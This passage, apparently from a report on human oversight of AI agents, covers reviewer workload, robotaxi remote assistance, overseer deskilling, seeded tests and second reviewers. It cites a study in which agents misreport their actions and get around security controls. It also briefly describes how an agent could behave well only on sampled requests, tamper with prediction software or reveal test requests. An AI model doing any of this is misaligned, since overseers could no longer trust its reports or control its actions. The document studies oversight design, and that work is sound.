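When organisations ignore this, a person can become what *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) calls a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a failure of an automated system over which they had little control, and so protects the system and its makers. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which takes the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open and was letting cooling water escape. A control panel light showed only that the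 system had sent the signal to close the valve, but operators took it to mean that the valve was closed. Later accounts put much of the blame on the operators' mistakes.

A more recent case is harder to judge. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software never recognised her as a pedestrian, and Uber had set the car's built-in emergency braking to stay off while the computer was driving. Some months before, the company had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. The safety driver had been looking at her phone. US investigators named her inattention as the probable cause, but faulted Uber for supervising its drivers weakly and doing too little about the complacency that automation encourages. Prosecutors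 decided not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Uber's driver was partly responsible, because she could have watched the road. But Uber had designed a job in which she sat alone for hours with almost nothing to do, and only she faced a criminal penalty. Delegating oversight of an AI agent can create the same imbalance, because it also provides someone to blame.

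The record in clause 8 gives Keller some protection against this. If it shows that the changed account number was on his screen and that he never rang the supplier, he is responsible for the mistake. If the screen showed only "weekly supplier payments", the owner should ask the software's maker why, and ask herself why she never looked at what he was approving.

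## Giving overseers the time, information and skill to judge

Tom Keller, the joinery's bookkeeper, now has written authority to refuse payments, no reason to favour the supplier, and a screen that shows the account number. He can still approve the wrong order. Suppose the agent proposes buying 40 oak boards from the usual supplier at the usual price. The customer changed her mind on Monday and wants ash, but she told only the owner. The owner would refuse the order immediately, but Keller could study it for ten minutes and find nothing wrong, because the screen doesn't show what the boards are for.

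A firm of six can fix this with little effort. The owner writes a one-line note on each job, such as "Brandt kitchen, ash, needed by the 14th", keeps it where Keller can see it, and updates it when the job changes. A reviewer at the AI supplier would need notes like these for every customer, and the time to read them.

### What the agent leaves out

An overseer also depends on the agent's account of its own work. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 Reddit posts and found 6,623 descriptions of agents failing their users. In 10.3% of these, the agent had misreported its actions. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after reporting otherwise. People mostly post about what annoys them, so the figure doesn't show how often agents misreport.

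Mittal and colleagues then showed 73 experienced users examples of such failures, sorted into 23 kinds, and asked how serious each was and how easy it would be to notice. Users tended to rate the more serious kinds as harder to notice (the rank correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders). For example, they rated getting around a security control as both serious and hard to notice. The study didn't test which failures users would actually catch. Users who had experienced a failure also rated it as milder and easier to notice, so part of the pattern may be fear of the unfamiliar. If the pattern is real, however, overseers are likely to miss the worst failures most often.

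Most agents show their work as a long chronological log. Mittal and colleagues recommend organizing it by what the user asked for, and giving the overseer evidence from the system itself, such as screenshots, instead of the agent's own report. The payment software should fetch the supplier's old account number from the firm's records and show it beside the new one on Keller's screen. A faulty or hijacked agent could make the numbers match if it filled in both.

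### How many requests one person can review

Suppose a supplier's review team serves 20 agents, each of which makes 12 requests an hour, and a careful review takes 30 seconds. The team's 240 requests an hour would need 120 minutes of review. One reviewer would fall behind by an hour's work every hour. Two would have to work without a pause, and would still fall behind because they couldn't make up the time lost when no requests arrived.

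Reviewers need spare time to clear the backlog after a busy spell, and the less they have, the longer each backlog lasts. For one reviewer, with requests arriving at random and reviews varying in length, the standard formula for the average wait is

wait = *S* × *u* / (1 − *u*)

where *S* is the average length of a review and *u* is the share of the reviewer's time that reviews take up. With 30-second reviews, a reviewer who is busy half the time keeps requests waiting for 30 seconds on average. At 90% the wait is four and a half minutes, and at 99% it is about 50 minutes.

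A team of three can handle the 20 agents comfortably. The supplier might then sign up a few more customers without hiring anyone:

| Agents served by three reviewers | Share of reviewers' time in use | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67% | 13 seconds |
| 25 | 83% | 42 seconds |
| 28 | 93% | 2 minutes 12 seconds |
| 29 | 97% | 4 minutes 41 seconds |
| 30 | 100% | grows without limit |

Going from 20 agents to 25 adds half a minute to the wait, and going from 28 to 29 adds two and a half minutes. In practice the wait at 30 would level off, because an agent waiting for an answer makes no new requests, but the customers would be paying for idle agents.

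Sharing reviewers among many users does shorten the wait. If each of the three reviewers served a third of the 20 agents separately, the average wait would be a minute instead of 13 seconds, because one reviewer could be idle while another had a queue. The supplier's staff can therefore answer faster than a bookkeeper who is equally busy.

Reviewers under pressure can shorten the queue by looking less closely. If the team serving 29 agents cuts its reviews from 30 seconds to 20, its workload falls from 97% to 64% and the queue almost vanishes. The manager sees the shorter queue at once, but may not hear about the missed frauds for months. Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds per claim, which is about as short as a review can be.

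Reviewers are likely to drop the most useful checks first because those take longest. If one request in 20 needs a five-minute phone call to a supplier, the average review rises from 30 seconds to 43.5, and reviewing requests from the original 20 agents takes 97% of the team's time instead of 67%. A reviewer who skips the calls looks efficient but would miss the joinery's false account number.

Being conscientious doesn't give an overseer more time for reviews. An employer can provide it by hiring more reviewers, running fewer agents, or having the agents request reviews less often. Gaube and colleagues count the time available for reviews among the organisation's responsibilities.

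### What robotaxi companies disclosed

Robotaxi companies already employ people to help AI on behalf of users who will never meet them. When one of Waymo's driverless cars encounters something ambiguous, its software can send a question to a remote assistance agent, who is an employee or contractor. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported that, as of 17 February, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly one agent for every 43 cars.

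Waymo needs few remote agents because they don't watch the cars. An agent answers one car's question, usually within seconds, then returns to a shared pool to wait for a question from any car. Passengers don't choose the agent and can't tell whether the agent is rushed.

Senator Edward Markey had asked seven companies about this work earlier that month. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied on the same day as Waymo, and the other five followed in March. According to Waymo's letter, its agents check whether a car is empty or clean, answer questions about the scene, and suggest a path around an obstacle. They can't steer or brake, and the car's software can reject their advice. About half work in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest in two cities in the Philippines.

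A senior team, all in the United States, deals with collisions, the police and towing. It can also move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, though by February it had done so only in training. After a Waymo car hit a pupil in Santa Monica, an agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The pupil reported minor injuries.

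Waymo and the other six companies withheld how often their cars ask for help, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Waymo's 70 agents on duty are enough. Its 400,000 rides a week come to about 34 an hour for each agent. If each ride produced one question that took 30 seconds, the agents would be busy 28% of the time. At three and a half such questions per ride, they would be busy almost constantly.

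Waymo points out that the cars resolve most of their requests for help before an agent responds, and that they send fewer requests per mile as the software improves. But the fleet has also grown. Rivers (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, that a recall covered all 4,488 of Waymo's cars. If there were still seventy agents, each would now have about 64 cars, but Waymo may have hired more since February.

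Markey's office objects most strongly to the staff in the Philippines, who hold local driving licences, not American ones. It also notes that the signal between car and agent takes 250 milliseconds one way for them, compared with 150 for staff in the United States. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that Markey has asked the US road safety regulator to investigate. The extra tenth of a second matters little when an answer takes several seconds anyway, but the licence matters more because an agent may have to recognise a traffic rule. Waymo replies that it trains all its agents in local road rules.

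However, an agent in Michigan made the best-documented mistake. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody in it stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas. The bus was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered no, and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), doesn't yet give a cause.

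The car had done the right thing until it received the advice. It was able to reject bad advice but didn't, presumably because the agent's answer concerned what the software was unsure about. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, so the agent's mistake may be an easy one to make. But unlike the drivers, the agent had only one question to answer.

Robotaxi staff also have an easier job than Keller in one respect, because the car alerts them when its confidence is low. Gaube and colleagues distinguish "handover", in which a human takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits, from "error detection", in which the human has to spot a fault in what the system does. Robotaxi staff mostly do something like handover. Keller has to detect errors, since his agent's output shows as much confidence in the fraudulent invoice as in the real ones.

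### When every agent asks at once

The waiting times in the table assume that requests arrive independently, but a single event can trigger many at once. In December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked an agent to confirm. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday, and a spike in their requests created a backlog. Some cars waited for answers in already jammed streets, and Waymo eventually paused the service.

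A team that has plenty of time on an ordinary day can't absorb such a spike. If 700 cars each sent a question in the same minute and 70 agents took 30 seconds over each, the last cars would wait about four and a half minutes, blocking the cars behind them. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a law school research centre, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so somebody may have had to free them in a particular order, which is hard for agents who deal with each car separately.

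Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and called the episode an "operational management failure". Waymo responded by giving the cars information about power cuts so they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This shortens the queue because the software makes more decisions without a person. That may well be right for junctions the cars already handle, but it also removes the check when a person would have said no.

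Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and can take cars out of service when those staff are overloaded. A supplier of payment agents could similarly slow its agents down when its reviewers fall behind. Late payments would annoy customers, but the reviewers could keep making their phone calls.

### Whether overseeing wears down skill

A reviewer with enough time may still lose the skill to judge. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared that operator is for the rare case the machine can't handle. Keller learned what hinges cost by entering hundreds of invoices. If the agent enters them for three years, he may no longer notice that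 a price is absurd.

Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which heavy users of AI showed weaker critical thinking and vigilance, and one in which people who wrote essays with a language model had less connected brain activity. They also describe experienced programmers who assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Much of this evidence comes from people using AI for their own work, and writing an essay is very different from approving a payment.

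Closer evidence comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025), which studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for spotting growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, the doctors found growths that can turn into cancer in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the system arrived and 22.4% in the three months after. The study was not a randomised trial, and the patients or workload may also have changed. But it measured how well doctors spotted a danger that no machine had pointed out, which is the ability an overseer needs.

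Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that they consider possible, though they don't report a case of it. Developers often train AI systems on users' reactions, including approvals. Because a tired overseer approves whatever reads smoothly, this training could teach the agent to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make the next overseer even less attentive. The risk would be largest at a supplier that trains its agent on its own reviewers' approvals, because those reviewers see the most requests and have the most reason to hurry.

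Their remedies fall into six groups. The first slows the overseer down at important moments, for instance by asking Keller to write down what he expects to pay before he sees the agent's figure. The second saves the overseer's attention by using software to check whatever needs no judgement and by grouping related actions for review. The third is monitoring for warning signs, such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers may misuse the data to judge performance.

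The fourth group is training, including regular work without the AI. The fifth covers breaks, rotation and shifts. The sixth covers the job itself: choosing people with the right expertise, removing targets for volume, and making sure that overseers gain nothing by approving. Unlike most of the others, breaks and rotation still work when the overseer is too tired to notice that they are needed.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the view that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan already under way, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. They also respond to the view that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree in part, but note that explanations are useful only to someone still able to question them, can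 inspire undeserved trust, and do nothing about long shifts.

The third objection is that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated. They argue that training on human preferences can't achieve this alone if the people giving the feedback have stopped paying attention. This is their strongest reply where training relies on human feedback. They concede that developers increasingly use feedback from AI instead, which avoids tired raters but also removes one of the ways people correct the system.

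Handing oversight to a delegate can speed up the loss of skill or slow it down. A full-time reviewer may lose skill faster than a user, because they see far more approvals and may do no other work. But an employer can set aside time for the reviewer to practise, which nobody does for a user. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* proposes that people who oversee AI should regularly work without it, as pilots must fly without the autopilot. Keller could enter one day's invoices by hand every two weeks. That would use up some of the time the agent saves the joinery, and the owner may be tempted to cancel the practice in the first busy month.

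### What training, pauses and displays achieve

Training alone does not keep people from being misled by an AI's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult a language model's advice. Half of the doctors received error-free advice. For the others, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the six cases. Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, while those given the flawed advice scored 73.3%.

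Because every doctor had the training, the trial can't show how much it helped, and untrained doctors might have done worse. But it shows that 20 hours of training were not enough to protect doctors from plausible mistakes in their own field. Waymo's programme is more specific. Its agents practise on recordings of real events and must pass a test for each type of request before they may answer it. They retrain every six months, and if they make a mistake, they immediately lose their certification until they have had further training. Waymo hasn't published how many mistakes its agents make, so outsiders can't tell how well this works.

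Interrupting people's habits works better in the laboratory. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to make their own choice before seeing the AI's, some had to wait for its advice, and some saw the advice only if they asked. These participants followed wrong advice less often than people who simply received it with an explanation, but they least liked the designs that helped them most. A supplier that wants satisfied customers therefore has a reason to remove these steps, while an employer can insist on them, which is one point in favour of giving oversight to staff.

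Pauses also take up reviewers' time. Ten extra seconds on every request would raise the three reviewers' load with 20 agents from 67% to 89%. If the software paused only the one request in ten that involves a new account or a large sum, the load would rise to about 69%.

Better displays seem to help with speed more than with accuracy. For *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) designed a clearer way to show the steps an AI agent had taken on a computer and tested it with people looking for the agent's errors. The participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate. The time saved is still useful if reviewers spend it on phone calls, but the added confidence could do harm because people who feel sure are less likely to call.

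Employers' rules on breaks vary widely. European airports normally let staff look at X-ray images of hand luggage for no more than 20 minutes at a time, followed by at least 10 minutes of other work or rest. May Mobility, a robotaxi company in Michigan, told Markey that its remote staff take a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts, three or four days in a row, with lunch and other breaks away from their desks. The jobs differ, since an airport screener faces a steady stream of images and a remote agent may wait a long time between questions. Neither company reported in its letter how error rates change over a shift. An employer could find out within a few months by recording when each mistake happens, and then set breaks accordingly.

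### A human in the counterfactual loop

If software could predict what a careful overseer would decide, the overseer would hardly need to look at any requests. A proposal known as the "human in the counterfactual loop" relies on this. It works as follows:

1. Each time the agent needs a verdict, the software makes a random draw with a very small chance, such as 0.001% (1 in 100,000), of consulting the overseer.
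2. Without knowing the result of the draw, the software predicts what the overseer would answer if consulted.
3. The agent acts on the prediction, whatever the result of the draw.
4. If the draw selects the request, the overseer receives the full context and gives a verdict, perhaps days after the agent has acted.

The rare consultations give the software real answers to predict and examples to learn from. They also keep the overseer in practice. Because the overseer can take days to answer, a panel could fill the role, with the owner, the bookkeeper and an outside accountant discussing each case. In principle, a whole electorate could also fill it.

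The 20 agents in the earlier example, running day and night, would make about 2.1 million requests a year. Reviewing each for 30 seconds would take 17,520 hours. If each request had a 1 in 100,000 chance of being selected, the software would select about 21 a year. Three people could each spend two hours on every selected request, for a total of 126 hours, and think about it far more carefully than a reviewer working through a queue.

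The software could also make better decisions than hurried reviewers. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, or about 2,100 a year. Hurried reviewers who catch half would let about 1,050 through. If the panel would refuse every harmful request, and the software predicted those refusals correctly 95% of the time, about 105 would get through. Before relying on the software, the supplier can test this by recording a sample of requests, having the panel consider them at length, and comparing how often the software and the hurried reviewers match the panel's verdicts.

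If the predictor errs, though, the consultations are too rare to reveal it. The software wrongly approves 105 harmful requests a year, and the draw would select one of them about every 950 years. A supplier with 1,000 customers of this size could pool their consultations and find about one such error a year, but in that time the software would have approved about 105,000 harmful requests.

Consulting people more often about risky requests helps. Suppose large payments and new accounts make up 1% of the 2.1 million requests and include all the wrongly approved ones. If the panel reviewed 5% of this group, it would see about 1,050 requests a year, including five harmful ones that the software had approved. At ten minutes per request, the full review would take one person 175 hours.

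Some verdicts depend on facts that the software doesn't have. It may correctly predict that Keller would ring the timber supplier about a changed account, but it can't work out from his habits what the supplier would tell him. It should then predict that he would refuse to answer before making the call. Somebody still has to make that call, even if the software handles everything else, and the agent should hold the payment until then.

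The arrangement also depends on the AI agent cooperating. An agent with aims of its own could ignore the predicted verdict, or behave well only on the selected requests if it could identify them. The supplier would have to keep the selection secret from the agent, and run both the prediction and the payment lock on software that the agent can't change. Ordinary approval has much the same weakness, since an agent that can pay without Keller's security key doesn't need his consent, but the prediction adds another part that such an agent could tamper with.

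## Testing overseers and adding a second reviewer

The joinery's owner has given Tom Keller the time and information he needs, but she can't tell from his approvals whether he uses them. When he rings a supplier about a changed account, the supplier usually confirms the change and he approves the payment, as he would have if he hadn't rung. She could ask Eva Roth, the accountant, to watch him, but then somebody would have to check that Roth was watching.

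### Who checks the checker

Rahman showed in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012) that this chain can end with the first checker. The 2010 working-paper version starts with Ann, who owns a restaurant and employs Bob to compare the till with the bills every night. Only Bob knows whether he has counted the money. If Ann pays him a flat wage, he can skip the count and report that all is well. If she pays a bonus for reporting a mismatch, he will report one every night without looking, and if she pays a bonus for reporting no mismatch, he will report that instead, again without looking.

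Rahman's solution is for Ann to secretly take money out of the till now and then. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he doesn't, so he has to count the money to find out which answer will earn him his wage.

The same idea works when the monitor watches a person. The owner usually tells a worker to work but sometimes secretly tells him to shirk, and the monitor has to report which he did. Suppose the monitor would need 1 euro to make up for the effort of checking, and the owner orders shirking one day in 20. The owner pays the monitor 1.05 euros for correctly reporting work, 20 euros for correctly reporting shirking, and nothing for a wrong report. A monitor who checks every day earns about 2 euros a day on average, or 1 euro after subtracting the effort. A monitor who never checks also averages about 1 euro, either by always reporting work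 or by always reporting shirking. If the owner pays slightly more for correct reports, checking becomes the monitor's best choice.

No third person has to watch the monitor, because any shortcut that changes his reports will sometimes make him give the wrong answer and lose pay. If a shortcut never changes his reports, whatever the worker does, the owner loses nothing. For example, if Bob weighs the coins instead of counting them and always gets the right total, Ann has no reason to object. He might then look for a shortcut to the shortcut, but the same argument applies, and with a finite number of methods he eventually runs out of shortcuts that would both benefit him and go unnoticed.

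At the joinery, the AI agent is in the worker's position. The owner has a false payment request sent to Keller and rewards him for refusing it. Nobody makes the payment, so the test takes up only a few minutes of Keller's time.

The reward for catching a test, or the penalty for missing one, has to grow as tests become rarer. If Keller values the effort of a proper check at 50 cents and one request in 50 is a test, the reward or penalty must amount to at least 25 euros for him. With one test in 1,000 requests, the minimum is 500 euros. An employer who can't offer or threaten that much has to test more often.

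Ann could also save Bob's wage by denying that she had taken any money, so somebody must record each test before it starts. The scheme fails if the worker tells the monitor what the owner told him to do, because both can then avoid effort. An AI agent that knew which requests were tests could also reveal them, even by accident.

Real frauds cause a further problem. Bob receives nothing if he reports a mismatch on a night when a waiter took money but Ann did not. Keller would likewise lose pay for refusing a real fraud. He would still refuse suspicious requests if most of them were tests, but he could fairly complain. The owner should therefore also reward refusals of real requests that turn out to be fraudulent.

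### False bombs at the airport

A seeded test is a harmless imitation of a dangerous request, placed among real ones to see whether the overseer refuses it. Rahman lists many examples of similar tests. Retailers hire mystery shoppers, US investigators have smuggled nuclear material across the border to test the guards, and companies that pay people online to judge images mix in some images whose quality they already know.

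The best data on testing overseers comes from airport security. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. When the screener reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was a test image. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it, so that a test can't hide a real weapon. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, analysed four years of these tests at a European airport, covering 1.2 million test images and 728 screeners.

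To check whether the scores reflected how well screeners find real items, Buser and colleagues compared them with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people recruited by the airport tried to carry real prohibited items past the checkpoint. Staff found the item in 79% of these tests. Screeners who scored better on the false images also did better with the real items. A score one standard deviation higher went with an increase of almost half in the odds of success, roughly the difference between catching 79% and 85%. But screeners caught a larger share of the false images than of the real items, so a score of 90% doesn't mean that a screener would stop 90% of real bombs.

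One reason may be that some of the false images look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 of them. About a third showed a visible flaw or an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem was far more common when the software put the weapon among loose items in a tray (65%) than in a bag (8%). Screeners who learn to look for such flaws will score well without getting better at finding weapons.

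Screeners' scores at the airport studied by Buser and colleagues rose over the four years. The screeners may have improved, or they may have come to recognise the test images, since the airport replaced as little as 10% of the set each year. Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easy images when the average score approaches 90%.

Seeded tests may also keep people alert. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which people found a smaller share of the targets when 2% of images contained one than when 50% did. When targets were rare, they looked at fewer objects and decided sooner that no target was there. Probably fewer than 2% of invoices are fraudulent, so without tests Keller might go months without seeing anything worth refusing.

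### A test for the bookkeeper

Suppose Keller receives 200 requests a month. If the owner follows the airport's example and makes about 3% of them tests, Keller gets six tests a month, on random days. The owner asks Roth to write them, because Keller would recognise the owner's style. Roth copies real invoices and changes one thing in each, such as the account number, the quantity or the date of an invoice the joinery has already paid. If Roth changed only account numbers, Keller could learn to check nothing else, which would leave a gap that a fraudster could exploit and the tests couldn't detect.

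Some tests should make refusal uncomfortable, for instance by including a note that the owner wants the bill paid by noon. Unlike a false image in an X-ray picture, such a request also tests Keller's willingness to refuse. *Human review*, by Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, lists a similar test as one option for people who review AI decisions. In this "mystery shopping", an organisation gives reviewers deliberately misleading information when they disagree with the AI.

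The owner tells Keller at the start that there will be tests, but not when. The agent shouldn't know when either, so the payment software inserts the test requests and blocks the payment even if Keller approves it. Roth enters each test in the log beforehand. The supplier doesn't need to know about the test, because if Keller rings to ask about the supposed account change, the supplier will truthfully answer that nothing has changed.

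The software tells Keller that the request was a test as soon as he answers, so that he doesn't spend the afternoon reporting an imaginary fraud to the bank. If he approved the request, he and the owner review it together that day to find out why he missed the danger. She also rechecks recent real payments of the same kind, because he may have missed a real fraud for the same reason. If the screen caused the mistake, she handles such requests until the software's maker fixes the screen.

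If Keller misses several tests, he needs training. At many European airports, screeners who score below the minimum must retrain and pass an image test before they return to the X-ray machine. The owner should also count how often Keller refuses ordinary requests, because otherwise he could pass the tests by refusing everything.

### How many tests are enough

Suppose Keller catches all 30 tests. An overseer whose true catch rate is 90% has about a 4% chance (0.9<sup>30</sup>) of doing the same, so the owner can be 95% confident only that Keller's catch rate on such tests is above about 90%. After *n* tests without a miss, the lower limit at this confidence is roughly 1 − 3/*n*. Keller would need to catch 299 tests in a row to show that his rate is above 99%. Requiring a perfect score would also be unfair to good overseers, since someone who catches 95% of tests has only about a one in five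 chance of catching all 30.

A more useful question for the owner is whether Keller is a 90% overseer or a 70% one. She sets a number of misses that she will tolerate and sees whether he stays within it:

| Tests | Misses allowed | Chance that a 90% overseer passes | Chance that a 70% overseer passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 93% | 38% |
| 20 | 4 | 96% | 24% |
| 41 | 7 | 95% | 5% |

With ten tests, more than a third of the poor overseers would pass. Testers need 41 tests to keep the rates of passing poor overseers and failing good ones to about 5% each, and more than 130 to tell a 90% overseer from an 80% one as reliably.

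At six tests a month, Keller would need almost seven months to complete 41. The owner could fit them all into one month, but then a fifth of his requests would be tests, which would make him unusually watchful. An AI supplier can get results within a week. In the earlier example, three reviewers share 240 requests an hour, so each would see about 2.4 tests an hour and finish 41 in 17 hours of work. However, the owner would have to rely on the supplier to write difficult tests and report the results honestly.

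Ranking reviewers who are all fairly good takes longer still. Buser and colleagues measured how much of the difference between screeners' scores reflected ability instead of luck. It took an average of 125 tests per person for that share to reach 70%, the usual minimum for a rough comparison. Before a score has consequences for someone, such as compulsory training, the share should be at least 80%, which took 214 tests, and ideally above 90%, which took 481. In the last six months of the data, when screeners' scores had become more alike, reaching 90% would have taken 728 tests each, and nobody had done that many.

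### When checks become rarer

An employer that is satisfied with its overseers will be tempted to test them less. *Monitoring, Motivation and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) examines what happened when a company checked its staff less at 16 call centres. The staff rang people to ask for donations to charities and other non-profits, and their pay rose with the number of pledges they obtained. The company paid them before the donations arrived, so they could invent pledges. To discourage this, head office rang some of the donors back and deducted any pledges they denied making.

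Each of these checks cost as much as the original call, and the chief executive wanted to know how few would be enough. For the experiment, the company raised the actual share of pledges it checked from 10% to 25%, to measure the cheating accurately. But it varied how many of the bad pledges it reported back to each centre, so that checking looked laxer to some employees. Neither the employees nor their immediate supervisors knew about the experiment.

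A significant fraction of the employees cheated more when checking seemed to decline, while a substantial proportion didn't respond at all. Those who could easily find another job didn't take the most advantage, though economists might expect them to because they had less to lose. According to Innovation Growth Lab, which keeps a database of such trials, the employees who cheated more tended to see the employer as unfair or uncaring. This doesn't prove that unfair treatment caused the cheating, because people who are inclined to cheat may also judge their employers harshly.

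Inventing a donation is more deliberate than failing to ring a supplier, and it brings in money instead of saving time. Still, the experiment suggests that the owner can't tell in advance whether Keller would stay careful without tests. The checks that employees noticed discouraged cheating, and head office measured the cheating with checks that only it knew about. If the owner wants to cut back on tests, she could have Roth quietly recheck more of Keller's past approvals for a few months to see whether his mistakes increase.

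### What a second reviewer adds

Instead of testing Keller more often, the owner could have Roth review the same payments, with either of them able to refuse. If each misses 30% of frauds, it is tempting to multiply and conclude that both miss only 9%. That is correct only if their errors are independent. When the same frauds tend to fool both of them, the formula is

P(both miss) = *m*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub> + *ρ*√(*m*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *m*<sub>1</sub>)*m*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *m*<sub>2</sub>))

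where *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> are their miss rates and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.5, the result is 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.195, so 19.5% of frauds get past both. Roth still catches 70% of all frauds, but only 35% of the ones that Keller lets through, and those are the only ones for which the joinery needs her. At a correlation of 1 she would add nothing.

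Adding a second reviewer can increase the share of frauds missed. If Keller and Roth each relax because the other is also checking, their miss rates might rise from 30% to 45%. With a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, 32.6% of frauds would get past both of them, more than the 30% Keller missed when he worked alone.

The comparison of Claude Code's testers with Anthropic's classifier provides real figures for pairing a human reviewer with a program. The classifier let through 116 dangerous commands. The testers would have refused about 16 of these if their errors had been independent of the classifier's, but they refused only 6, so 110 got past both. The commands that the classifier missed were also harder for people to recognise as dangerous.

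The owner has to give her reviewers different information to check if she wants their errors to be less correlated. Two people reading the same screen will both miss an account number that it doesn't show. Keller could ring the supplier while Roth compares the payment with the past year's invoices, so that a fraudster would have to get past both checks. The owner can estimate the correlation by sending both reviewers the same 100 tests. If each misses 30, both should miss about nine of the same tests when their errors are independent, and 19 or 20 when the correlation is 0.5.

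### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals have long relied on second reviewers. Before a nurse gives a patient certain medicines, a second nurse must verify the drug, the dose and the patient. Researchers followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital in Sydney as they gave 5,140 doses. For 3,563 of these, hospital policy required an independent check, in which the second nurse reaches an answer before hearing the first nurse's. Only 36 (1%) received one. For 92.5%, the first nurse had already told the second at least one detail, such as the name of the drug, which makes it easy to agree with the first nurse.

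Among the doses that required a check, the researchers counted 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 per 100 without. The count includes every departure, other than wrong timing, from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, so many of the errors may have been harmless. Each check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average, which added up to about 133 hours of nursing a day across the hospital.

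Voluntary checks looked more useful. Where policy left the choice to the nurses, they asked for a second check on about a quarter of doses. Those doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 for the rest. Nurses with less than two years' experience asked more often, which suggests that people ask when they are unsure. A colleague may pay more attention when asked a real question than when asked for a routine signature. But the researchers didn't assign the checks at random, so the checked doses may have differed from the rest in other ways.

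The Sydney data can't show whether independent checks work, because nurses almost never checked independently, and other studies rarely help. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) reviewed 13 studies and found insufficient evidence that two checks prevent more errors than one. Of the three good-quality studies, one found a benefit, one found none, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the double-checking rule. Only three of the 13 reported whether and how they had distinguished independent checks from non-independent ones.

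The Institute for Safe Medication Practices replied to that review in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, which accepts that good studies are scarce but defends independent checks if hospitals use them judiciously. Some evidence supports this. In a small simulation with planted errors, 7 of 21 pairs of nurses who had to double-check found the errors, compared with 2 of 22 pairs who didn't have to, though two thirds of the double-checking pairs still missed them. An audit of medication errors, *Associations of person-related, environment-related and communication-related factors on medication errors*, found that errors were less likely to be harmful where staff had double-checked.

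Nurses have understandable reasons for not double-checking properly. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 14 studies, lists interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medicine rooms and the lack of a free colleague. Some nurses also thought the check was unnecessary. Training combined with visual reminders improved compliance, and so did barcode systems that record who checked what, but few studies evaluated these measures. Two signatures also don't show whether the second person thought independently. Zhao and colleagues recommend requiring the check only where the risk is high and giving staff the time and space to do it properly.

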